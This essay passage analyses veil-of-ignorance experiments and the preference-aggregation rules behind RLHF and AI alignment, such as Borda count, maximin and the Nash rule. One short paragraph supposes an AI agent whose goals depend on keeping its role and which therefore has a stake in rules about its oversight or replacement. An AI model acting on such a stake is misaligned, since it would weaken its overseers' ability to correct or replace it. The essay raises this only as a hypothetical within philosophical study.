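The exercise also makes people calculate and think about others, which might have the same effect without any impartiality. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, explain how one of the 2019 experiments controlled for this. Its 735 participants considered a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. One group imagined a 1/10 chance of being the passenger and the other a 9/10 chance. Both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but only the first gave all ten people equal chances. That group was later more favourable to cars that minimise deaths. Some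 of the gap may have arisen because the second group had just been encouraged to side with the passenger and stuck to that answer. According to the 2019 paper, anchoring of this kind can't explain its results as a whole.

The 2021 experiments took place in the United States during a peak of the pandemic, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. In the scenario, a 65-year-old patient arrives just before a 25-year-old, only one ventilator is left, and whoever gets it will live to 80. Participants in the veil group imagined a 50% chance of being each patient and said whom they would want the doctor to save. All participants then judged whether giving the ventilator to the younger patient was morally acceptable.

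In the larger of two experiments, with 1,256 participants after exclusions, 61% of the veil group said it was acceptable, compared with 53% of the others. The difference came from people over 30.

| Age of participant | Acceptable, without the veil exercise | Acceptable, after the veil exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Only 37 of the people aged 60 or over did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks, so the last figure is imprecise. If we include those who failed the checks, it falls to 55%, still far above the 33% for older people who didn't do the exercise. This is good evidence that a veil can offset self-interest, at least briefly.

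### Principles for an AI assistant

Both sets of experiments suggest that people behind a veil care a good deal about the total. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies of a game about harvesting trees, and analysed the answers of 2,101.

Each participant belonged to a group of four whose fields had very different numbers of trees, and earned a bonus for each tree harvested in their own field. The participant chose a rule for the group's AI assistant, which could either collect as many trees as possible by helping the people with the best fields, or help the people who were worst off. Participants behind the veil chose before learning which field they had, and those in the control condition chose afterwards. The other three players were bots,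 but the researchers disclosed this only in the fourth study.

The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst off. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds were twice as high behind the veil.

| Study | People recruited | Version of the game | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Described in words and charts | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | The same, with more people | 2.6 |
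| 3 | 891 | Played in real time | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The first study's estimate is very uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 37.6. The two large studies are a better guide.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would stand by their choice once they knew their position. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would want for another round. They were most interested in people whose first choice had helped them but would now help somebody else. In the second study, when people in this position had first chosen to help the worst off, 66% of those who chose from behind the veil kept that rule, compared with 30% of the control group. When they had first chosen the largest harvest, only about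 three in ten in either group kept it.

Weidinger and colleagues compare this to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, but there is a simpler explanation. The control participants in this comparison knew they had a poor field when they chose to help the worst off. Many of them were probably helping themselves, which would explain why they switched when they got a better field. The veil group chose without knowing their field, so it probably contained more people who believed in the rule. The veil may therefore not have made anyone more committed. The second round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by sticking to a principle.

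### Caution and concern for others

Someone behind a veil might help the worst off because they fear ending up in that position or because they care about whoever does. Kariv and Zame (2009), in the talk *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, tried to separate these motives by giving students at UCLA and Yale Law School three versions of the same task. In each, a student divided a budget between two accounts, which usually had different prices.

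- In the risk version, a coin toss decided which account the student received. Nobody else was involved.
- In the sharing version, the student received one account and a stranger received the other, with no element of chance.
- In the veil version, a coin toss decided which account went to the student and which to the stranger.

Suppose the budget is $12, and a dollar of payment costs $1 in the first account and $2 in the second. Behind the veil, a student who wants the highest average spends everything on the first account, so one person gets $12 and the other gets nothing. A student who follows maximin gives each person $4. A student who follows the Nash rule with a fallback of zero gives the first person $6 and the second $3, the affordable split with the highest product. Choices from many such budgets can therefore reveal a student's rule in much more detail than one choice between two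 options.

If a student cares only about their own money, the stranger's payment doesn't matter to them, so the veil version is the same gamble as the risk version. Kariv and Zame prove that, under some standard assumptions about rational choice, such a student must choose alike in both. Many of the selfish students seemed to do so, but a substantial number didn't. Most students were nearly consistent within each version, but their preferences ranged from utilitarian to Rawlsian, so an average over all of them would describe few of them well.

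Weidinger and colleagues summarise another experiment, in which Schildberg-Hörisch found that people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst off when their decision also affected others than when it affected only themselves, a difference that caution alone wouldn't produce.

Weidinger and colleagues go further and argue that fairness matters much more than caution. In their first study, a questionnaire about attitudes to risk explained about 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and people who have just picked the rule for helping the disadvantaged are likely to describe it as fair. This probably inflated the figure for fairness but not the one for risk. In the fourth study, moreover, the veil made people more likely to help the worst off even though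 they knew that the other players were bots, which is hard to explain as fairness to others.

### Why the results differ

We can compare the findings by asking what Harsanyi's and Rawls's rules would each recommend in these experiments.

| Choice | Highest average | Maximin | What people did behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income principles | No guaranteed minimum | Highest possible minimum | Most groups chose the highest average above a set minimum |
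| Footbridge | Push | No preference | Became more likely to approve of pushing |
| Ventilator | Save the younger patient | Save the younger patient | 77% wanted the younger patient saved |
| Harvest | Collect the most trees | Help the worst off | Most chose to help the worst off |

The footbridge dilemma has only two outcomes for each person, living or dying. Someone dies whatever happens, so maximin gives no answer. Any chooser who prefers a better chance of living will favor the push, however cautious they are. Under Buchak's formula, pushing is worth r(5/6) and not pushing is worth r(1/6), and the first is larger for any risk function r that rises with probability. Caution begins to matter when there are intermediate outcomes, as there are with income.

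The ventilator dilemma doesn't separate the two rules either. If the older patient gets the ventilator, the two patients die at 80 and 25. If the younger one gets it, they die at 65 and 80, which is better both on average and for the person with the shorter life. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues call saving the younger patient the utilitarian choice, but a follower of Rawls who compared whole lives would also choose it.

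Only the income and harvest experiments put Harsanyi's and Rawls's rules in conflict, and they offered different options. The harvest game had nothing like a guaranteed minimum, as if Q had been removed, leaving those who preferred it to choose between P and R. The harvest game's majority for helping the worst off is therefore compatible with what Frohlich and Oppenheimer found, and Weidinger and colleagues themselves suggest testing mixed principles.

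How researchers describe the odds may also matter. Huang and her co-authors stated the probabilities and asked people what they would selfishly want, which invites them to compare expected outcomes. Frohlich and Oppenheimer told most groups that places would be random but hid the possible distributions, and Weidinger and colleagues don't report asking participants to work out probabilities. Rawls would expect more caution when people lack that information. But the experiments also differ in their options and stakes, so we can't tell from them how much the description of the odds contributed.

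### Position and outlook

If the perspective objection is right, people will still choose from their own standpoint when they don't know their position. The ventilator experiment tests this directly, because everyone in the veil group considered the same two patients and the same 50% chance. In that group, 83% of participants aged 18 to 30 said they would want the doctor to save the younger patient, compared with 62% of those aged 60 or over. The two age groups gave almost identical answers to the moral question that followed, which is why Huang, Bernhard and colleagues say that the exercise eliminated self-serving bias. But the age groups' answers to the veil question itself differed, perhaps because the older participants placed more value on the years between 65 and 80 or found it harder to imagine being 25 again.

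One of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students illustrated the problem by saying, "I'm planning to be making a hell of a lot of money," when the group was supposed to be choosing for people who could end up anywhere.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer checked whether the students' backgrounds predicted which principle their group chose, and found no such effect. Polish students differed from North American ones in their economic hopes and attitudes to risk, yet nine of the 12 Polish groups and all 14 comparable North American groups chose a guaranteed minimum. The check isn't very sensitive, because there is little variation to explain when nearly every group chooses the same principle.

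The researchers found that the students' views on redistribution only weakly predicted the choice of principle. They welcomed this link, since a group's decision ought to reflect what its members think. But a critic can object that these views are the kind of outlook a veil fails to remove. Both are right, because the veil was only supposed to stop people from favouring their own position.

In the first of the harvest studies, by contrast, political orientation explained at most 2.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil. This suggests that people with different politics may be able to agree on a rule, though the study only tested a choice about harvesting trees. Weidinger and colleagues point out that other veil experiments have given fairly stable results across countries, but all their participants lived in the United Kingdom. Most of the evidence from these experiments comes from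 university students and paid online survey participants.

The experiments also bear on the part of the objection about the designer. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the two rules with "A" and "B", people still saw charts of who would get what, but the veil no longer had a clear effect. That study was small and may have missed an effect, but the result suggests that the words "most disadvantaged" contributed to the veil's effect. Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, varied how many people gained or lost in a distribution and by how much, and found several biases known from people's choices about gambles.

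Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results held up better. When they removed every mention of justice from the instructions for some groups in Maryland, the average minimum was $12,413, compared with $12,125 for similar groups that had read about justice. The minimum also hardly changed when they described the payments as deductions from a $40 credit. Each comparison involved only a few groups, so the results don't rule out a moderate effect.

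An experiment can show that a setting affects what people choose, but not which setting is right. The labels *A* and *B* may be fairer because they don't prompt anyone, or worse because they make it harder to see what is at stake. Checking the results against our moral intuitions may also help less than Rawls hoped. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that cognitive biases shape both those intuitions and choices behind the veil. If so, agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems.

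### Language models as choosers

A large language model is an AI system trained on a collection of human writing to predict text. It has no childhood, salary or citizenship, so Neuman suggests that it might come closer to Rawls's imagined chooser than a person can. A model might reach impartiality by combining many identities, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere", rather than by taking identity away as Rawls tried to do.

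He presents this as a hypothesis, and he gives four explanations of why a model's answers might sound impartial:

1. The model reasons much as Rawls recommends. It ignores who benefits and protects basic liberties and the worst off.
2. It produces a statistical compromise between the positions in its training text.
3. It repeats the views of the people who write most of that text, such as academics, lawyers and journalists, especially in English.
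4. Its developers have rewarded it for sounding fair and inclusive. This happens in post-training, the stage at which they turn a base model, which only continues text, into a helpful assistant.

A model that recommends a higher minimum income could be doing any of these things, and we can't tell which from the wording of its answer. Neuman proposes changing the facts in a question one at a time to see what the model responds to.

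He suggests first comparing the model's ordinary answers with those it gives when told that it is rich, poor, an employer or a worker, and when told that it doesn't know its position. He would also invent groups, such as Orins, Belans and Taves, and state their size, income and health, because the names of real groups might lead a model to repeat a familiar political argument. If the model treats the Taves differently when only their name is changed to a familiar one, it is responding to the name.

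Another test describes a society in which a historically dominant group is now poor and a historically marginalised one controls most of the wealth. A model that follows the difference principle should favour whichever group is worst off, while a model that has learned to sympathise with particular groups may not. The results need careful interpretation, because history can be a legitimate reason for treating groups differently. Someone who thinks past victims deserve compensation would also hesitate to favour the formerly dominant group.

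Neuman also suggests varying the odds, giving the model an equal chance of being each person in one condition and population-weighted chances in another. These conditions are the same, since an equal chance of being each person already makes the model more likely to belong to a large group. The useful contrast is with an equal chance of belonging to each group. Suppose 80% of people are Orins, 15% are Belans and 5% are Taves, and the model has to choose between two policies.

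| Policy | Orins | Belans | Taves | Average over people | Average over groups | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 6 | 1 | 8.95 | 5.67 | 1 |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.95 | 6.67 | 6 |

A model that maximises expected utility should choose X when it is equally likely to be any person, and Y when it is equally likely to be in any group. If it chooses Y both times, it may be using maximin, or it may have learned that people approve of answers that help the worst off. Neuman says a model's choices should depend on what the veil hides, not just on the word "fairness". The people in Weidinger and colleagues' fifth study didn't clearly pass this demanding test, since the veil had no significant effect on them once the descriptions were gone.

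Comparing base models with post-trained ones could help test the fourth explanation. If a concern for the worst off appears only after post-training, it probably comes from the developers. The second explanation is harder to isolate, because a compromise between many human positions might also be unaffected by names and vary with the odds.

In the abstract of the draft, Neuman announces data comparing people, base models and fine-tuned models on moral dilemmas, but the draft contains none. There seems to be no later version with results and no published experiment that runs this set of tests on named models, so for now the view from everywhere is a proposal.

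Neuman discusses several reasons to doubt it. Prosperous and well-connected people produce much more of the surviving text than others, and outsiders write many of the descriptions of marginalised groups. A developer could add more writing by neglected groups to the training data, but would then face the designer's problem again, having to decide whether to weight voices by population, by vulnerability or equally.

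Passing every test would also establish less than the name "view from everywhere" suggests. One model could ignore group names, respond correctly to the odds and still choose X every time, while another could pass the same tests and favour Y whenever the odds allowed. Both would be impartial between Orins, Belans and Taves, but they would disagree about how much the Taves' low score matters. Although a language model has no position of its own to hide, its training still gives it an outlook.

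Neuman adds that a model may come to have a position of its own. A chatbot loses nothing when taxes rise, but an AI agent with a lasting role in an organisation, and goals that depend on keeping that role, could be affected by rules about oversight or replacement. A veil for such an agent would also have to hide from it whether it was human or artificial.

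## Choosing an aggregation rule for an AI system

An AI system that serves many people has to combine their preferences somehow, whether or not it has interests of its own. Developers combine preferences in at least three places.

Training is the most familiar case of aggregation in an AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer then fits a reward model, which scores answers to predict these choices, and trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Raters often disagree, but the reward model gives each answer a single score.

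Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. This leaves the model to weigh one person's concerns against another's in cases the drafters did not foresee. In an earlier trial, Anthropic (2023) drew up 75 principles from public input. Participants agreed about most statements, but the polling tool also identified two separate opinion groups. Combining such answers into one document requires a way to handle the statements on which the groups disagree.

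Finally, some systems make decisions that affect several people at once, such as which patient gets a kidney or who receives donated food. The assistant in the harvest experiment was a simple example of such a system.

A developer who wanted to follow Harsanyi, Rawls or Nash could use one of these formulas:

| What the developer maximises | Formula | Closest to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n | Harsanyi | P |
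| Reward of the worst-off group | min(a₁, …, aₖ) | Simplified Rawls | R |
| Sum of log gains | log(r₁ − d₁) + … + log(rₙ − dₙ) | Nash | Q |

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards that an answer or policy gives n people, a₁ to aₖ are the average rewards in k groups, and d₁ to dₙ are people's fallbacks. In the last column, Ana, Ben and Cleo are each a group of one, and every fallback is zero.

### What pooled ratings add up to

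Standard RLHF uses none of these formulas. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it and half a point for every option they rank equal to it.

Ana gives P two points and Q one. Ben, who is indifferent between P and Q, gives them 1.5 each. Cleo gives R two points and Q one. P and Q therefore tie at 3.5 points, and R gets 2. In the idealised version of RLHF, training doesn't change the relative probability of two answers with equal scores, so whichever of P and Q the original model was more likely to give would remain more likely.

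Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of the result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. With the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, when both are averaged over the answers it might be compared with. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the answer that wins more often on average must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

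A Borda count does not measure how strongly people feel. If P were worth 1,400 to Ana instead of 14, it would still get two points from her. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, most of whose users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that seeing the information lowers reward by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 20 for the other 20%. Showing it would raise average reward by 3.2, but four out of five ratings would go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that ignoring intensity is not always bad, since a system that catered to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

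Real raters are less predictable than this. RLHF usually models the probability that a person prefers one answer to another as 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference in reward. Under this model, P beats Q in 51% of comparisons and R in 58%, while Q beats P in 49% and R in 66%. Q therefore has the higher average win rate and the higher score, even though P has the highest average reward and narrowly beats Q in direct comparisons. If Ana's advantage from P over Q were ten times as large, P's win rate against Q would rise only from 51.4% to 51.6%.

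Halpern and colleagues explain that a Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers with narrower but stronger support. Q benefits from this. Critics object that the same tendency can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

How a developer collects and cleans the ratings can also change the aggregation rule. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Many developers instead collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win.

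Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. Cleo prefers R to Q and Q to P. If she claims to like Q best, Q's total rises to 4.5 and beats P's 3.5, which is better for her than the tie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person by lot and follows their ranking. Cleo then has no reason to lie, but she has at least a one-in-three chance of getting P.

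### What the newer work adds

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have studied how much of the lost information developers can recover. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already shown that comparisons alone aren't always enough to identify which answer has the highest average reward. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents a method that recovers average utility, but only under further assumptions about how preferences vary.

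Other researchers accept some loss as unavoidable and ask how large it can be. They measure it by distortion, the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward a method delivers in the worst case. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and η represents how reliably raters pick the answer they like better. Halpern and colleagues report that when each rater makes one comparison and η is large, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2. For standard reward learning without the penalty for changing the model, the worst-case distortion is at least about η and may grow as fast as η². The loss grows as raters become more consistent, because a rater who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how much better it is.

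Nash learning from human feedback achieves the limit of η/2. It is named after Nash's idea of an equilibrium between two players, not the Nash product, which it doesn't maximise. Each player proposes a mixture of answers and tries to win the comparison. The method can therefore handle majority preferences that form a cycle, by spreading probability over the answers in the cycle. In the example, any mixture of P and Q would be an equilibrium, since they tie with each other and both beat R. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether such a guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups of users at once.

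Asking each rater for more than one comparison helps too. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with an answer worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the Nash rule ranks the first higher because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. With one comparison per rater, each answer wins half the time, as if everyone were indifferent. If we asked again, though, indifferent raters would contradict themselves half the time, while raters with strong preferences would mostly repeat their answers. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater give enough information to apply any welfare rule, but the developer still has to choose which one.

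*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several methods that make the choice of aggregation rule explicit, including MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to raise the reward of the worst-off group. It also notes that some of the work connecting these methods to social choice is still in preprint.

### Principles for AI behind a veil

A developer could ask what principles people would choose for an AI system if they didn't know how it would affect them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) proposes this as one of three ways to find principles for AI. The others are to look for principles that people with different beliefs already share, such as human rights, and to combine their views by voting or deliberation.

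Gabriel thinks the search for the true moral theory is the wrong place to start. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* argues, following Rawls, that even if we found that theory, reasonable people would still disagree, and we probably couldn't persuade them by evidence and argument. Building the theory into a powerful technology would then impose some people's values on everybody else. A fair procedure for choosing principles might avoid this.

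Gabriel borrows Rawls's thick veil. He says it is hard to predict what people would choose behind it without knowing what kind of AI they are choosing for, but he thinks they would plausibly want the technology to be safe, open to human control and widely beneficial. People who agreed on all this could still disagree about P, Q and R, because wanting benefits to be widely shared doesn't determine how much Ana should give up for Cleo. The designer would also have to supply something like a list of primary goods. For a chatbot, this might include accurate information and privacy, but people will weigh those differently.

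In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward a more ambitious proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. One worry is that many people might still want to deny rights to women or gay people. A suggested remedy is to put the extrapolated people behind a veil of ignorance, so that anyone who voted to subordinate women would face a roughly even chance of being a woman.

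Some people sincerely believe that a hierarchy is good for everyone in it, including women. They could accept the even chance without thinking they were risking anything. Supporters of the veil reply that such people misjudge what it is like to be subordinate. The AI could simulate their chosen society, place them in one position after another, and ask again until their answers stopped changing. That might correct a factual mistake, but the designer would have to decide which lives to include and for how long. An AI that keeps altering people's experience until their answers settle may also be persuading them rather than finding out what they want.

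The designer must also decide whose values go behind the veil. Someone could object on behalf of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips that people reject its values only because they know they aren't paperclip-makers. Nobody would admit the machine on those grounds, so the designer needs a reason for including every human being but not every possible mind. The people behind the veil may disagree even after extrapolation, and the AI then needs an aggregation rule.

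### The designer's settings

The perspective objection applies to each of these proposals through the settings that somebody has to choose.

Deciding whose preferences should count is harder than deciding whom to ask. The people who rate an AI system's answers are often contractors, who may differ from its users and from others it affects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that a reward model trained on such ratings follows an implicit aggregation rule and doesn't represent society's preferences. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts everyone affected as a stakeholder, which can include the whole public.

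How people are grouped can matter as much as who is included. Suppose a developer who wants to help the worst-off group puts Ana and Cleo in one group because they live in the same region. Their average is 7.5 under P, 6.5 under Q and 5 under R, while Ben gets 6, 6 and 5. The lowest group average is now 6 under both P and Q, and 5 under R. R was the maximin choice when each person was a separate group, but it now ranks last because Ana's high reward offsets Cleo's low one in their average.

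Raters also use scales differently, so developers may convert each person's scores to a common range. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) describes as mild the assumption that everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1. It makes a large difference here:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Q | 0.44 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.19 | 0.44 |
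| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Q now has both the highest sum and the highest minimum. The conversion makes Ben's step from 5 to 6 count as much as Ana's step from 5 to 14. This is fair if the original numbers differed only because people use rating scales differently, but not if Ana had more at stake.

The Nash rule also needs a fallback. For an AI system this could be a refusal to answer, the previous model's answer, or whatever each person could get without AI. In the original table, suppose Ana is assured 8 without an agreement, while Ben and Cleo are assured nothing. R would leave Ana worse off than the fallback, so the rule excludes it. The gains under P are 6, 6 and 1, and their product is 36. The gains under Q are 1, 6 and 4, and their product is 24. The Nash rule therefore picks P instead of Q. This switch happens once Ana's assured level passes about 7.3, although nobody's utility under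 any policy has changed.

The change may be reasonable if Ana has earned her 8 or has a right to it. But if she has it only because earlier systems served people like her better, the fallback carries that advantage into the new system. Rawls made this objection to giving the louder musician more evenings. A developer who uses the previous model as the fallback should therefore check who already does well under it.

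The result of a Borda count can also depend on which options are included, and in training a language model usually writes them. Suppose it produces a slightly worse version of Q, with utilities of 8.9 for Ana, 5.9 for Ben and 3.9 for Cleo. Nobody prefers this version to Q, but adding it as a fourth option breaks the tie between P and Q, giving Q 6.5 Borda points and P 5.5. Adding a slightly worse version of P instead would have broken the tie in P's favour. Neither addition changes the choice made by any of the three formulas in the first table.

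Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, which can skew the result of an aggregation rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. To use it, the developer needs a measure of similarity that doesn't rely on wording alone, since two answers with opposite meanings may differ only by a "not". Every rule is also limited to the listed answers, so it cannot pick a compromise that nobody wrote.

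### A panel behind the veil

The developer might hand these decisions to a panel whose members imagine that they could be anyone the system affects. But panellists can disagree, as the younger and older participants did about the ventilator. Suppose three of them rank the rules like this:

| Panellist | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Average | Nash | Maximin |
| B | Nash | Maximin | Average |
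| C | Maximin | Average | Nash |

Two out of three voters prefer the average to Nash, two prefer Nash to maximin, and two prefer maximin to the average. If they vote first on the average against Nash, the average wins but then loses to maximin. If they start with Nash against maximin, Nash wins but then loses to the average. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore choose the rule.

The panel could require unanimity, but then no rule would pass and the developer would carry on as before. It could draw lots, or ask another panel how to settle the matter, but that panel would need a decision rule too. Rawls avoids this regress by making his choosers reason alike, which real panellists don't.

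Bachmann and colleagues face the same difficulty when they consider how to weight different stakeholders. They recommend deciding this democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. That is sensible, but someone has to appoint the council and decide how it votes.

The regress can end if a panel finds a compromise that all its members accept, as most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups did. It can also end when the next decision makes no difference, as when majority voting and a Borda count would select the same rule. If neither happens, an institution has to decide, and its authority to do so has to come from something other than the veil, such as election by the people affected, or their power to challenge its decisions and replace its members.

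### Axioms, equal approval and public procedures

Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. It starts with axioms, which are conditions that a good rule should meet. One is unanimity, the Pareto principle that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem uses. Another is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the group's ranking of P and Q should depend only on how people rank those two. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) restates Kenneth Arrow's theorem that with at least three options, no rule based only on people's rankings can satisfy both axioms without making one person a dictator. The Borda count violates independence, which is why a worse copy of Q could help Q win. Rules that use more information than rankings can avoid this result, but they need comparisons between people or a fallback.

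Axioms are useful for finding faults. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model can violate even unanimity, by scoring an answer that everyone rejected above the one that everyone preferred. This can happen because the model relies on features that many answers share to score answers it has never seen, and the settings that best fit all the comparisons together may get a unanimous one wrong. But unanimity can't decide between P, Q and R, because Ana and Cleo disagree about every pair.

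A weaker aim is to rule out unacceptable options. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. It also requires that every exclusion be traceable to particular voters or options. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each accept any policy that gives them at least 4. Cleo rejects P, while everyone accepts Q and R. P is excluded because a clearly better option exists, but the choice between Q and R remains open.

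Dong and colleagues protect minorities by letting a group block a share of the options that matches its share of the population. With ten options, a fifth of the people can block the two that harm them most. If someone adds ten harmful variants of those two, there are twenty options, and the same people can block only four of the twelve harmful ones. The protection therefore depends on who writes the options.

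A system that makes many decisions can also share influence between groups over time. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study how to combine different groups' preferred weights in systems that rank people or answers by a weighted sum of their features. Suppose 60% of people want one set of weights and 40% want exactly the opposite. The average of the two points in the majority's direction, so the minority loses every comparison. Baharav and colleagues instead average the angles between the weights. The combined direction is then 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 degrees from the minority's. If features vary evenly in all directions, the majority agrees with 60% of the comparisons and the minority with 40%. This is attractive when the decisions have similar stakes, but less so when some matter much more than others.

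*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval" for political questions. Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view among others, not whether they agree with it. The AI should then give the answer with the highest approval rate among those that all sides approve at the same rate.

Suppose answer A gets 80% approval from one side and 20% from the other, B gets 45% from both, and C gets 70% and 50%. Strict equality selects B, although both sides approve more of C. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach together, which would select C. This version is better, and it amounts to maximin with each side's approval rate in place of utility. It doesn't depend on how large each side is, so it protects minorities, but someone still has to decide what the sides are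 and which positions are significant enough to include. For example, Stray discusses whether an AI asked about the shape of the earth should try to satisfy people who think it is flat. The method suits descriptions of a dispute better than decisions about who gets a scarce resource, where people care about the result as well as a fair hearing.

Public procedures deal more directly with who chooses the settings. Bachmann and colleagues identify points throughout development where people could decide collectively, starting with whether anyone should build the system at all. They cite alignment assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate about how AI should behave. Gabriel finds voting and broad deliberation more promising than a mathematical formula for combining preferences, because they can give principles wider legitimacy. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate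 AI ethics*, distinguishes publishing a document that anyone may reuse from letting others help write and revise it. He complains that Anthropic itself chose which experts to consult and which values to put first.

A majority can vote for a rule that harms a minority, so a public procedure may need axioms that limit which rules it can approve. But we can't use axioms to decide who should belong to the panel.

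### Why aggregate at all

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that aggregation is never morally neutral. Developers who hope to avoid moral theory by letting a system reflect what people want still have to decide who has standing, how to measure preferences and which procedure to use, and Baum and Slavkovik regard all of these as moral decisions. Aggregation moves the moral question into these decisions, where it may be harder to see. In RLHF, for example, a developer can run a Borda count without knowing it.

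The argument is convincing, but it doesn't give developers a reason to stop aggregating. If Ana wants one answer and Cleo another, a system that gives everyone the same answer has to favour one of them or find a compromise. Personalised answers avoid some of these conflicts, but not when a decision affects both people. A developer who consults nobody is still using a rule that gives all the weight to the developer's own view. Baum and Slavkovik say that social aggregation is sometimes helpful. It brings in information about other people that a developer lacks, and if the rule is explicit, critics can object to a particular setting.

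### Publishing and varying the settings

A developer could therefore publish the settings: who gave ratings, whom the rule counts, how it converts their scores, what the fallback is, who wrote the options and which formula combines the results. The next step is to change one setting at a time. For the policies in the original table, the report might look like this:

| Change | Average | Maximin | Nash |
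|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | R | Q |
| Everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1 | Q | Q | Q |
| Ana and Cleo count as one group | P | P or Q | Q |
| Ana is assured 8 | P | R | P |
| Dov, from across the border, also counts | R | R | R |

No policy wins under all three rules, Harsanyi's, Rawls's and Nash's, so the developer can't claim that an impartial method selected one. But the developer could reject a slightly worse copy of Q without choosing between the rules, because it wouldn't win under any of them.

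Choosing an aggregation rule may be easier in many real cases. Baharav and colleagues compared five ways of combining preferences on three real datasets. People's preferences in the original data were fairly similar, and every method gave each group at least its proportional share of agreement. The methods' results differed sharply only when the researchers selected participants who disagreed more. A developer could use the same kind of test to find the contested cases and take those to a public procedure.

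Publishing the settings shows raters like Cleo how to misreport, which is a reason to prefer rules that are hard to manipulate. A developer can also make a favoured result look secure by testing only changes that don't affect it. Outsiders should therefore be able to run their own variations, including ones that add people the developer left out.
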